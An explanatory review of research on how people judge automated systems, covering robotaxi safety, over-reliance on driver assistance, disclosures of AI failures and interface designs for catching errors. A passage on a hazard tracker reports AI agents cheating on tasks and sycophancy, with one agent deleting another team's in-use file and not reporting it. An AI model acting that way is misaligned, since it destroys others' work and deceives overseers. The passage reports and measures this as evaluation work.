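The largest gap in the evidence is about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that the IIHS study covers. Human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, about 1.1 would be expected in 50 million miles. If Waymos were as deadly as human drivers, there would still be about a 33% chance of seeing none (e^(−1.1)). By the 3/*n* rule for records without a failure, Waymo's record is compatible with up to 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

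At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. But Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. There is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, and it would be surprising if they killed more, but nobody has yet shown that they kill fewer.

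### Six in ten afraid

In February 2025, AAA reported that 6 in 10 American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. Only 13% would trust one, up from 9% a year earlier, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025). The share of drivers who are afraid has fallen, though not steadily, from three in four in 2016 (Automotive Fleet, *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). AAA also found that 74% of drivers had heard of robotaxis and 53% would not hail one, according to FI Magazine.

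*Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers grew less comfortable with robotaxis and fully automated private cars over those years, and more comfortable with automated trains and subways. Their most common concern at every level of automation was malfunction.

The public's main worry is that the machine will malfunction, which is hard to reconcile with step 3 of the argument, that people undercount added failures. But these surveys don't measure how many crashes people expect, so they can't show whether the public overestimates the number. Someone could estimate it correctly and still dread being in a car that nobody is driving.

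News coverage probably adds to the fear. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down two companies' programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The Uber car had an employee at the wheel to supervise it, and the NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone.

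A headline about a crash can leave out how a human driver might have done. In January 2026, a child ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Southern California, and a Waymo braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Defant reports Waymo's claim that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed, based on the company's own simulation. Even if the simulation is correct, it shows only that the crash was less bad than it might have been, which is hard to feel grateful for.

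In an AAA survey covered by Fortune (2018), 73% of drivers considered themselves better than average. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan argued in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021) that this belief leads people to demand far more safety from an automated car than from an ordinary driver. The IIHS figures show how this could happen. Waymo's 1.28 crashes per million miles is 68% below the human average. But someone who thinks they crash half as often as average expects 2.03 crashes per million miles from their own driving, and Waymo's rate is only 37% below that. For someone who thinks they crash a third as often as average, the difference is just 5%.

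This belief makes the car look worse by comparison, but it doesn't raise the number of crashes a person expects the car to have. The belief may also be mostly correct. If nine out of ten drivers have one crash each and the tenth, who drinks, has eleven, the average is two, so nine of the ten are better than average. A careful driver has a fair reason to want a robotaxi to be more than just safer than the average driver, although careful driving does little to prevent crashes caused by other people.

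Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, said in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record. He is probably right about the public mood, which is close to the opposite of what the argument predicts. People know that a computer can't get drunk, but most are still afraid to ride in a car driven by one.

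### Asleep in the back

Some robotaxi riders are so relaxed that they fall asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep with soft music playing on his way home from a friend's birthday party late at night. He woke to Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right.

Falling asleep suggests that a rider feels safe, but it isn't over-reliance, because passengers have nothing to check and couldn't take over even if they were awake. People sleep on trains for the same reason. If anything failed that night, it was how the car dealt with a sleeping passenger, since a taxi driver would have woken him.

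Not wearing a seat belt would be a better sign of misplaced confidence, since a belt still helps in a robotaxi. Of the 33 occupied Waymos in the IIHS crashes, 5 had at least one unbelted passenger. These numbers are too small to draw conclusions from, and the study has no comparable figure for back-seat passengers in ordinary taxis.

Riders' confidence seems roughly right, but their own trips are little evidence for it. Suppose someone takes 1,000 trips of five miles each. At Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, the chance of being in a reportable crash is about 0.6%. If Waymos crashed ten times as often, or about three times the human rate, the chance would still be about 6%. At either rate, more than nine in ten riders would finish their thousand trips without a crash, and would presumably feel equally safe.

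Riders also choose to ride, so they were probably less afraid than other people to begin with. Researchers would have to survey the same people before and after their first rides to know whether riding reduces fear.

### When the driver has to watch

Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers football team, had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for years. In 2026 he bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly assuming the system was on. His car veered into the oncoming lane and crashed, leaving him with broken bones and a concussion. He said afterwards that he had "zero worries" at 20 miles an hour with the system engaged, according to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*.

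The software wasn't driving during this crash, so it didn't make a driving mistake. Shanahan lost track of which mode the car was in, as pilots have done with autopilots, but he would hardly have reached for the phone if he had never owned such a system.

In other crashes the system was on. In 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot, an earlier assistance system, steered into a barrier on a freeway in Mountain View, California, and the driver died. The NTSB concluded that he didn't respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and was relying too much on Autopilot.

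Individual crashes can't show how common this is. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that many drivers trust assistance systems too much and that the monotony of supervising them can make people less attentive. In an AAA survey, which came closer to measuring perceived risk, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or Pilot Assist to drive the car without supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. They dangerously overestimated these systems, although many people in the survey had never used one. The survey also found a sharp rise in fear of fully self-driving cars, so the public can trust driver assistance too much and still be too afraid of full automation.

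Supervision is harder than it sounds because the driver has to catch nearly every dangerous mistake. Guy Mangiamele, who directs a company that tests car technology, told reporters that Tesla's system might go 500 or 1,000 miles before making a mistake. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and every mistake the driver misses causes a crash. The second assumption is too pessimistic, since many mistakes would be harmless. Human drivers in the IIHS study had a reportable crash about once every 246,000 miles. To do as well with the system, a driver would have to catch 245 of every 246 mistakes.

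Carscoops, retelling a *New York Times* report, repeats a warning that these systems may become more dangerous as they improve. If a better version made a mistake only once every 10,000 miles, the driver could miss about 4% of its mistakes and still match the average human driver. But someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would see a mistake only about once every ten months, and might well stop watching. The better system would lead to more crashes than the old one if the share of missed mistakes rose from 0.4% to 5%, but about half as many if it rose to only 2%. No study here measured how fast attention falls, so the warning is plausible but unproven.

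Some owners use assistance systems to make up for their own weaknesses. Tesla reposted a testimonial from a man with cerebral palsy and called the system "a guardian angel". Carscoops mentions a 72-year-old woman who struggles to see at night and says her Tesla kept her from hitting a pedestrian. The system may well have prevented that collision, but it relies on the driver to catch its mistakes, and she may not see what it misses in the dark.

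### Who feels safer than they are

| Step of the argument | The public, about robotaxis | Robotaxi riders | Supervising drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The machine lacks certain human failures | True | True, though remote assistants can err | Only partly, because a person still has to watch |
| 2. People take that as a sign of safety | Little sign of it | Not measured | True of some owners |
| 3. People undercount the added failures | Unlikely, since malfunction worries them most | Not measured | Probably true of many |
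| 4. The car feels safer than it is | Probably the reverse | No evidence of it | Probably true of many |

Supervising drivers are the only group for whom there is good reason to think that a car often feels safer than it is. Even for them, the absence of human flaws may not be the main cause. Shanahan stopped worrying after years of use, and a long run of good driving by the car would reassure even someone who had never thought about whether computers get tired. The owner with poor night vision fits step 2 better, because she values the car for lacking a human weakness.

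A survey could test these verdicts by asking each group how many crashes they expect in a million miles, then comparing the answers with the actual crash rates. This would be straightforward for Waymo. For assistance systems, the comparison would require crash rates that separate miles driven with the system on from miles driven with it off, and that also include crashes like Shanahan's, in which the driver mistakenly thought the system was on.

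Meanwhile, people's preferences are moving towards the riskier combination of an assistance system and a driver who has to supervise it. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers' choices shifted towards such cars between 2019 and 2025, whatever level of automation they had originally preferred.

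## Telling people in advance how a system fails

More than a fifth of Americans in the AAA survey expected a system with a name like Autopilot to drive unsupervised. For some people, this misleading name may be the first thing they learn about such a system. Its maker could give them more accurate information before their first trip, and the companies behind chatbots and medical software could do the same for their users. This information costs little to provide and can reach people before they have seen a failure, which matters when failures are rare.

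The content of an advance warning determines what it can correct. In the earlier arithmetic, an observer expects H − aR + bN errors, where *a* is the credit the observer gives for removed failures and *b* is the weight the observer puts on added ones.

| Disclosure | Example for a mole classifier | What it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "This system can make mistakes" | May raise *b*, by an unpredictable amount |
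| Overall accuracy | "Right on 90 moles in 100" | The total number of errors expected, whatever *a* and *b* were |
| Description of failures | "Often wrong when the photograph is tilted" | *b*, and where people expect the added errors |
| Comparison with people | "No worse late in the day, but often wrong on tilted photographs, which a dermatologist would read correctly" | *a* and *b*, and where people expect errors of each kind |

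Researchers have tested giving users general warnings, accuracy figures and descriptions of failures. They don't seem to have tested telling users how the system compares with people, which would answer the argument most directly.

### Which answers people check

A good disclosure makes people check the answers that are most likely to be wrong. Making them trust every answer a little less is easier but often achieves nothing, as an example with invented numbers shows.

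Suppose a classifier reads photographs of 1,000 moles and gets 900 right. A dermatologist working alone is also right nine times in ten, whatever the photograph looks like. If the clinic tells her nothing about the classifier's errors, she accepts every reading. If it warns her that the classifier can make mistakes, she rereads 200 moles but can only pick them at random. If it tells her that the classifier often misreads tilted photographs, she rereads the 200 tilted ones, which contain 60 of the classifier's 100 errors.

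| What the clinic tells her | Right readings accepted | Wrong readings accepted | Moles reread | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 0 | 900 |
| It can make mistakes | 720 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 200 | 900 |
| It often misreads tilted photographs | 760 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 200 | 940 |

A general warning makes someone checking a classifier's readings of moles accept a fifth fewer of them, whether they are right or wrong. The classifier made 20 errors on the moles she rereads, and she makes 20 of her own, so the extra work doesn't reduce the number of errors. A description of how the classifier fails leads to the same amount of extra work but prevents 40 errors.

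If she were right only 80% of the time, the general warning would reduce the number of correct readings to 880, while the description would still help. If she were better than the classifier, the warning would help a little, but rereading everything would help more. General warnings make the most sense when a check is quick and almost infallible, such as looking up the date of a battle.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) got a similar result in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school admission test or estimate numbers from pictures, then see a language model's advice and answer again. The researchers tested three ways to improve how people used the advice, including a disclaimer. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally didn't make people better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. They would have looked successful if the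 researchers had counted only how often people followed wrong advice.

### One number for accuracy

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach told people how accurate a model had been in tests, then let them see how well it did. Both the stated and the observed accuracy affected how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. The effect of the stated accuracy could also change with the observed accuracy. Ventura and colleagues cite later experiments in which observed accuracy often outweighed stated accuracy.

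Users may trust their own experience with a system over its published failure rate. This is sensible after hundreds of cases but risky after thirty, because thirty right answers in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

The published figure may also be wrong for the user's cases. Ventura and colleagues cite a review which found that skin-cancer classifiers matched or beat non-specialist clinicians on carefully chosen test images, but that their performance varied substantially from one set of images to another. A clinic whose nurses take photographs in a hurry can't assume it will get the published accuracy.

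### Where the failures are

The best evidence for describing failures comes from Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They gave people short descriptions of how well an AI did on particular groups of cases. Each of the 225 participants spotted fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. The descriptions could make people working with the AI more accurate by helping them notice its failures. They could also do so by leading people to rely on the AI more where it was more accurate, which a blanket warning can't do.

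A system's failures have to be found before they can be described, and later in 2023 Mozannar and colleagues automated this step in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their software looked for groups of cases in which people relied on an AI too much or too little, and a language model wrote a rule describing each group. People then learned the rules in a training session. The training improved accuracy by about 5% on a task with images, but was less effective when people answered questions with a chatbot's help.

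A newer experiment by Ventura and colleagues, run in October 2025 and published in May 2026, had a less encouraging result. They randomly assigned 418 adults in the United Kingdom to one of five introductions to the mole classifier. One introduction had no examples. Three had two example readings each, with the classifier confident in both, unconfident in both, or confident in one and unconfident in the other. The last had one example of each kind and included the notice that a small rotation, blur or change in brightness could greatly alter the prediction. Everyone also learned the classifier's overall accuracy.

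Each participant then judged fifteen readings. For each one, the screen showed the photograph, a melanoma score, a score for how familiar this kind of image was to the classifier, and a map of the areas that had influenced the classifier most. The researchers offered a bonus to the participants who best estimated the classifier's accuracy, which encouraged care without favoring generous or harsh estimates.

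People who read the notice about a serious weakness trusted the classifier more than those who saw no examples, although the notice was supposed to produce the best-calibrated trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, their trust in individual readings averaged 0.73, compared with 0.67 for those who saw no examples. Their estimates of the classifier's accuracy were also about six percentage points higher. A questionnaire on trust in the system as a whole showed no significant difference after the researchers allowed for participants' knowledge, experience and general readiness to trust.

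The experiment did not measure reliance. Participants rated the readings but never had to accept or reject one, or decide whether to see a doctor. The notice might have made them check the readings more, less or as much as before.

The notice itself probably didn't raise trust. People who saw the same two kinds of example without the notice averaged about 0.71, which didn't differ significantly from 0.67 or 0.73. A fuller introduction may make a system seem better understood. The higher trust also wasn't clearly a mistake, since all five groups' ratings were close to the share of readings that were right, although the researchers suspect this was a coincidence.

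The notice about rotation and blur was also little help in spotting the wrong readings, because the fifteen cases used ordinary photographs from the classifier's test set. Participants were never told which readings were wrong, which may explain why their trust didn't become better calibrated over time. In Cabrera's experiments, by contrast, the descriptions referred to groups of cases that participants encountered.

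Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people see matter more than what they read beforehand. The set of fifteen cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust in individual readings was from the classifier's performance, and the introductions explained about 3%. Some of that gap may arise because the classifier did better on some sets than on others. A person who rated every reading at 0.70 would be close to the classifier's performance on one set and far from it on another, without having learned anything from the cases. In the raw ratings, the sets and the introductions explained similar amounts of the variation, about 6% and 5%.

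### When an explanation reassures

An older experiment shows more clearly how information about failures can backfire. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain. An automated aid also indicated whether the soldier was in each picture. The students thought the aid was reliable at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one.

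The distrust didn't appear when the researchers had explained why the aid might err, for instance because the shading of a tree can look like a human form. Students who got an explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when this wasn't warranted. The explanation therefore prevented algorithm aversion in people with a good aid, but caused over-reliance in people with a bad one.

Slovic's work on unfamiliar hazards suggests that a mistake with a known cause worries people less than one that seems senseless, which could be a sign of anything. But people can know why a system fails without knowing how often it does. A clinic that explains to its staff why the classifier misreads tilted photographs should also tell them how many it misreads, or they may feel that they have dealt with the problem because they understand it.

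### Listing what was removed and what was added

A comparison with people could correct both parts of an observer's estimate, but only if it covers both the failures the machine removes and the ones it adds. The earlier observer gives half credit for the removed failures, overlooks the added ones and so expects 70 errors, the correct total. If the seller truthfully says that the machine never gets tired or angry, and the observer then gives full credit for the removed failures, the estimate falls to 40 and becomes less accurate.

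Sellers have a reason to mention only the human failures that a system removes. Those failures are easy to name, because everyone knows what tiredness does, and removing them makes good advertising. Sellers have to test the system to find the failures it adds, and naming those puts customers off.

Everyone in the experiment on moles read an introduction that came close to comparing the AI with people. It said that AI and humans may use very different methods to reach their predictions, but that this doesn't affect whether the predictions are valid. This is partly fair, since a strange method can work well. But different methods also tend to fail on different cases, and a reader could easily take the statement as a reason not to think about how the AI's failures might differ from a person's.

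A proper test would tell one group which failures the system removes, another which failures it adds, and a third both, then record which readings each group checks. Some of the cases would need to be tilted photographs.

### Does human-like wording matter?

Critics have long worried that describing AI as if it were a person leads people to misjudge it. If they are right, a disclosure that says a model "thinks" or "decides" might lose some of its benefit. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment on this with 815 people in the United States.

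Most participants read seven or eight pages of ordinary explanatory articles about either language models or the recommendation systems that choose what to show people online. The researchers had edited the articles into two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

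The wording made little or no difference. The researchers used Bayes factors, which can show evidence for no effect as well as for an effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen measures and was inconclusive on the other.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards they had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so reading in a single session can change opinions. The result on testing is weaker, because the questions about it were different before and after the reading and there was no comparison group. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text matters more than its style, though they don't rule out that years of human-like wording have an effect that one session doesn't.

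Hou and colleagues didn't ask participants how often a particular system fails, and nobody had to rely on one. Their finding doesn't contradict the experiment with "Morgan", in which a human-like logo and typed-out answers led people to hand over too much. In that experiment the system behaved like a person while people used it, whereas Hou and colleagues changed only how an article described a system. Companies that want users to judge their systems more accurately would probably gain more from publishing failures than from avoiding the word "thinks".

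### Published failure rates

Describing an AI agent's failures is harder than describing a classifier's, because agents do so many kinds of work. But the AI security company Gray Swan measures them and publishes the results by type in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The tracker reports on 17 sets of tests, including how easily attackers can misuse a model, how often it flatters users and how often it cheats.

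The cheating test gives agents 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the scoring or reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

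OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A single opinion about whether AI systems cheat would be badly wrong for at least one of them. Knowing which company made a model doesn't help much either, since two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

Few users could work out for themselves how a system fails, since even a model that cheats on 8% of tasks will often get through ten without cheating, and users may not notice when it does cheat. Good writing may also make users less likely to suspect that a model has cut corners.

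Failure rates by type also show differences that an overall score would hide. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's rates were 18.6% for cheating, 17.0% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% for "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users). The tests differ, so these percentages don't show which failure is most dangerous, but a company that uses the model to advise customers would look at different figures from one that uses it to write software.

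The tracker is still of limited help in deciding what to check. Each rate is an average over scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenario details private to keep them out of models' training data, but this also makes it harder for a company to judge whether the scenarios resemble its own work. The cheating test gives no rate for people doing the same tasks, so it can't show which failures come from using agents instead of people. It is also too new for anyone to know whether users who read it will check the right runs or switch to a different model. Switching from a model that cheats in 62.8% of runs to one that cheats in 0.8% would reduce the actual risk even if the user never checked anything.

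### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these disclosures for "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

Under Article 13, the provider of such a system (usually the company that developed it) must give clear instructions to the deployer (the organisation that uses it). According to the explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, the instructions should cover the system's "capabilities and limitations of performance". Article 13 requires them to include the level of accuracy and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, but the law doesn't require a comparison with people.

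A clinic would receive these instructions, but they would change what a dermatologist checks only if the clinic passed them on in a form she could use. Thirty pages on test conditions might satisfy a lawyer, yet she could read them without learning that she should check tilted photographs more carefully.

Article 14 requires designs that let people oversee the system. Providers must enable the overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of that bias, and that the duty will be difficult to enforce. A general reminder that people tend to over-rely on machines also describes the user rather than the system, so it doesn't help the dermatologist decide which 200 moles to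 reread.

Neither article applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit will apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, which would probably include a mole classifier sold as a medical device, will apply from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management.

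The European Commission says that providers have had a simpler duty since 2 August 2026, which is to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. In the experiments with news articles and tweets, a label of that kind did not change the average reader's trust.

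## Interface designs that help people catch machine errors

A dermatologist who learns that a mole classifier often misreads tilted photographs may forget this within months. A warning beside each reading would not depend on her memory. Designers can show a statement of uncertainty, a confidence score or an explanation there, and they can also require her to do something before she accepts the reading.

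An interface can help people catch errors by flagging the machine's readings that are most likely to be wrong, or by making a check easier to do or harder to skip. A message doesn't help in any of these ways if it appears equally often on right and wrong readings and the user can dismiss it with a click.

### Doubt in words

A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, which researchers can use to measure its confidence in the answer it gives. Users normally see only the written answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much information about confidence the written answer leaves out. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 exam or trivia questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate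 the chance that each answer was right.

The first of the researchers' two measures was calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy. Suppose someone is 90% sure of 20 answers, of which 14 are right, and 60% sure of another 20, of which 12 are right. Their confidence is 20 points too high on the first group and matches their accuracy on the second, so the average error is 10 points, or 0.10. The *calibration gap* is how much larger this error is for people's confidence in the model's answers than for the model's own confidence.

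The other measure was discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The *discrimination gap* is the difference between the model's score and people's. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but most of it did not reach readers.

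In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of how confident the model actually was. People were more confident in the answers when the wording was more confident. The researchers then estimated the effect of always matching the wording to the model's confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match.

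| Model | Calibration gap, ordinary wording | Calibration gap, matched wording | Discrimination gap, ordinary wording | Discrimination gap, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.160 | 0.046 | 0.162 | 0.057 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.137 | 0.071 | 0.144 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.024 | −0.030 | 0.188 | 0.092 |

The negative number means people became slightly better calibrated than the model. All three models are old, but the method would work with any model whose confidence is informative.

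The improvement is probably a little smaller than the table suggests. Nobody in the experiment used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence, and the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, people's discrimination rose from 0.59 to 0.69 with the best cut-offs, but only to 0.65 on average across all cut-offs tried.

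UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, announced that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models, but the choice of questions may explain part of the overestimate. The researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure, to cover the full range of confidence. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from, so someone who expected its usual performance would have been overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain people's overconfidence in PaLM 2, which scored almost the same on both sets (50% and 51%).

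Matched wording showed participants which answers were doubtful, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate, because most of them didn't know the subject and had no better answer to give. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A warning is more useful to someone who can check the answer, such as a dermatologist who sees "not sure" beside a reading and can examine the mole herself or send it for a biopsy.

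### Scores that are right on average

A confidence score can be accurate on average and still useless for finding errors, even though it looks more precise than "somewhat sure". Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a system that is right 60% of the time and attaches a score of 0.6 to every answer. The score is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use it to decide which answers to check.

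Here are two possible scores for a mole classifier that gets 900 of 1,000 readings right. (The numbers are invented.)

| Score on the screen | Wrong readings | Errors among the 200 readings she rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 1,000 readings | 100 | 20, since she has to pick at random |
| 97% on 800 readings and 62% on the other 200 | 24 among the 800, 76 among the 200 | 76, since she picks the low scores |

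Both scores are perfectly calibrated, but she finds almost four times as many errors with the second for the same work. Buyers therefore can't tell which kind of score they are getting when a company advertises "well-calibrated confidence."

Real scores are in between. Yona and colleagues reviewed methods for measuring a language model's confidence on factual questions and found that discrimination is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the rest are wrong. With discrimination of 0.71, it would also withhold 52% of its right answers, and with 0.85, about 28%. They therefore suggest that models give doubtful answers but hedge them. This keeps the useful answers but leaves the checking to the user, and errors the model is confident about would still carry no hedge.

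Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when an AI's displayed confidence is misleading. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, then saw an AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The AI was a script that answered ten of the puzzles correctly. Its label was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one on eight puzzles, the reverse on seven, and medium on the other five.

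Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with fitting labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. When the AI was right but its label was low, people tended to reject its advice. With fitting labels, people who had started with a wrong answer kept it 0.54 times as often as they switched to the AI's right one. With misleading labels, they kept it 6.29 times as often as they switched. People in an earlier pilot had solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so participants had much to gain from good advice.

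The opposite mistake, giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, also became more common when the label was misleading. But on the same kind of measure it rose only from 0.14 to 0.46, so people who had been right still mostly stayed right. In this experiment, understating the AI's confidence was more of a problem than overstating it.

The 20-point gain is close to the most that labels could achieve, since each fitting label matched whether that particular answer was correct, which no real confidence score can do. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles, always in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the result. Over the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label matched whether the answer was correct only eight times, about the rate expected by chance. Participants still rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence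 advice.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

Explanations are supposed to help users see where an answer goes wrong, but a system can also give reasons for a wrong answer, and a reader who doesn't examine them closely may notice only that there are some. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than when the model gave only its level of confidence.

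The explanation may also fail to describe how the system reached its answer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that many explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so the two must differ somewhere, and users can't tell where. The researchers propose that experts test a system's outputs against real results instead of trying to explain them afterwards. Schneier and Sanders warn that language models can also invent plausible explanations for their own mistakes.

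A user may not need to know how a system reached an answer if the explanation makes the answer quicker to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that she can end her lease with a month's notice. She can check this in a minute if the chatbot gives her the number of the relevant clause, but she has to read the whole lease if it only explains the usual purpose of notice periods.

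The value of a quick check is easy to calculate. If a user thinks the chance of an error is *p*, and an undetected error would cost *L*, a check that would catch it is worth making only if it costs less than

*p* × *L*.

Suppose an uncaught error would waste an hour of the user's time. A user who thinks 1% of answers are wrong should spend at most 36 seconds checking each one. If 5% are actually wrong, it is worth spending up to three minutes. This user would skip a worthwhile one-minute check but would still do a twenty-second one. A designer who shortens the check from one minute to twenty seconds can therefore help people who underestimate how often the system fails, without changing their estimate.

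Designers can help people catch machine errors by linking to the source, highlighting the part of a photograph that matters, or splitting a long calculation into steps. *AI Watchdog* describes a data analysis tool that showed its assumptions and intermediate goals in a form users could edit, which made it easier for them to check and correct the work.

### Making people think first

Some designs make users think before they accept an answer. Psychologists call these *cognitive forcing functions*, and doctors already use them in the form of checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. Some participants had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others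 got the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and a comparison group had no AI.

The simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, because it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. When it was wrong, people picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and 48% of the time if they had a forcing function. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with a forcing function, up from 8% without one. But people without any AI found it 49% of the time, so most of the harm from the wrong suggestions remained. On a stricter measure, which also required choosing the best replacement, the fall in over-reliance was small and not statistically significant.

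Across all the meals, people with forcing functions found the right ingredient about as often as people without them (57% against 56%). They did better when the AI was wrong but, judging from the published averages, slightly worse when it was right (roughly 67% against 72%). Some of their improvement seems to have come from being more suspicious of the AI in general, which would be worthwhile only where following bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

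This experiment is also known for showing that people dislike the designs that help them, but its evidence for that is weak. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but their willingness to use the system often was only slightly lower (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5), and the difference wasn't significant. People who did better when the AI was wrong liked and trusted it less, but someone who keeps catching a system's mistakes has a good reason to like it less, whatever the design.

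A newer experiment suggests the opposite. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked about 300 people to predict which students would drop out of university, using grades, family background and tuition payments. The AI was right on 11 of the 15 cases. Half of the participants had to make their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and they accepted more of its wrong predictions than the other half did. The researchers estimate that the odds of accepting one were about 60% higher. They suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to a second opinion.

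The tasks may explain the difference. Someone who has looked carefully at a plate of food can notice that an ingredient is missing from the AI's list, but nobody can tell from a student's grades whether she will drop out. Thinking first therefore gave participants an opinion but no way to test the AI's. The explanations didn't help either, because they highlighted the three facts that best fitted the AI's prediction, even when the prediction was wrong. Only four predictions were wrong, so the result may also depend on those particular students.

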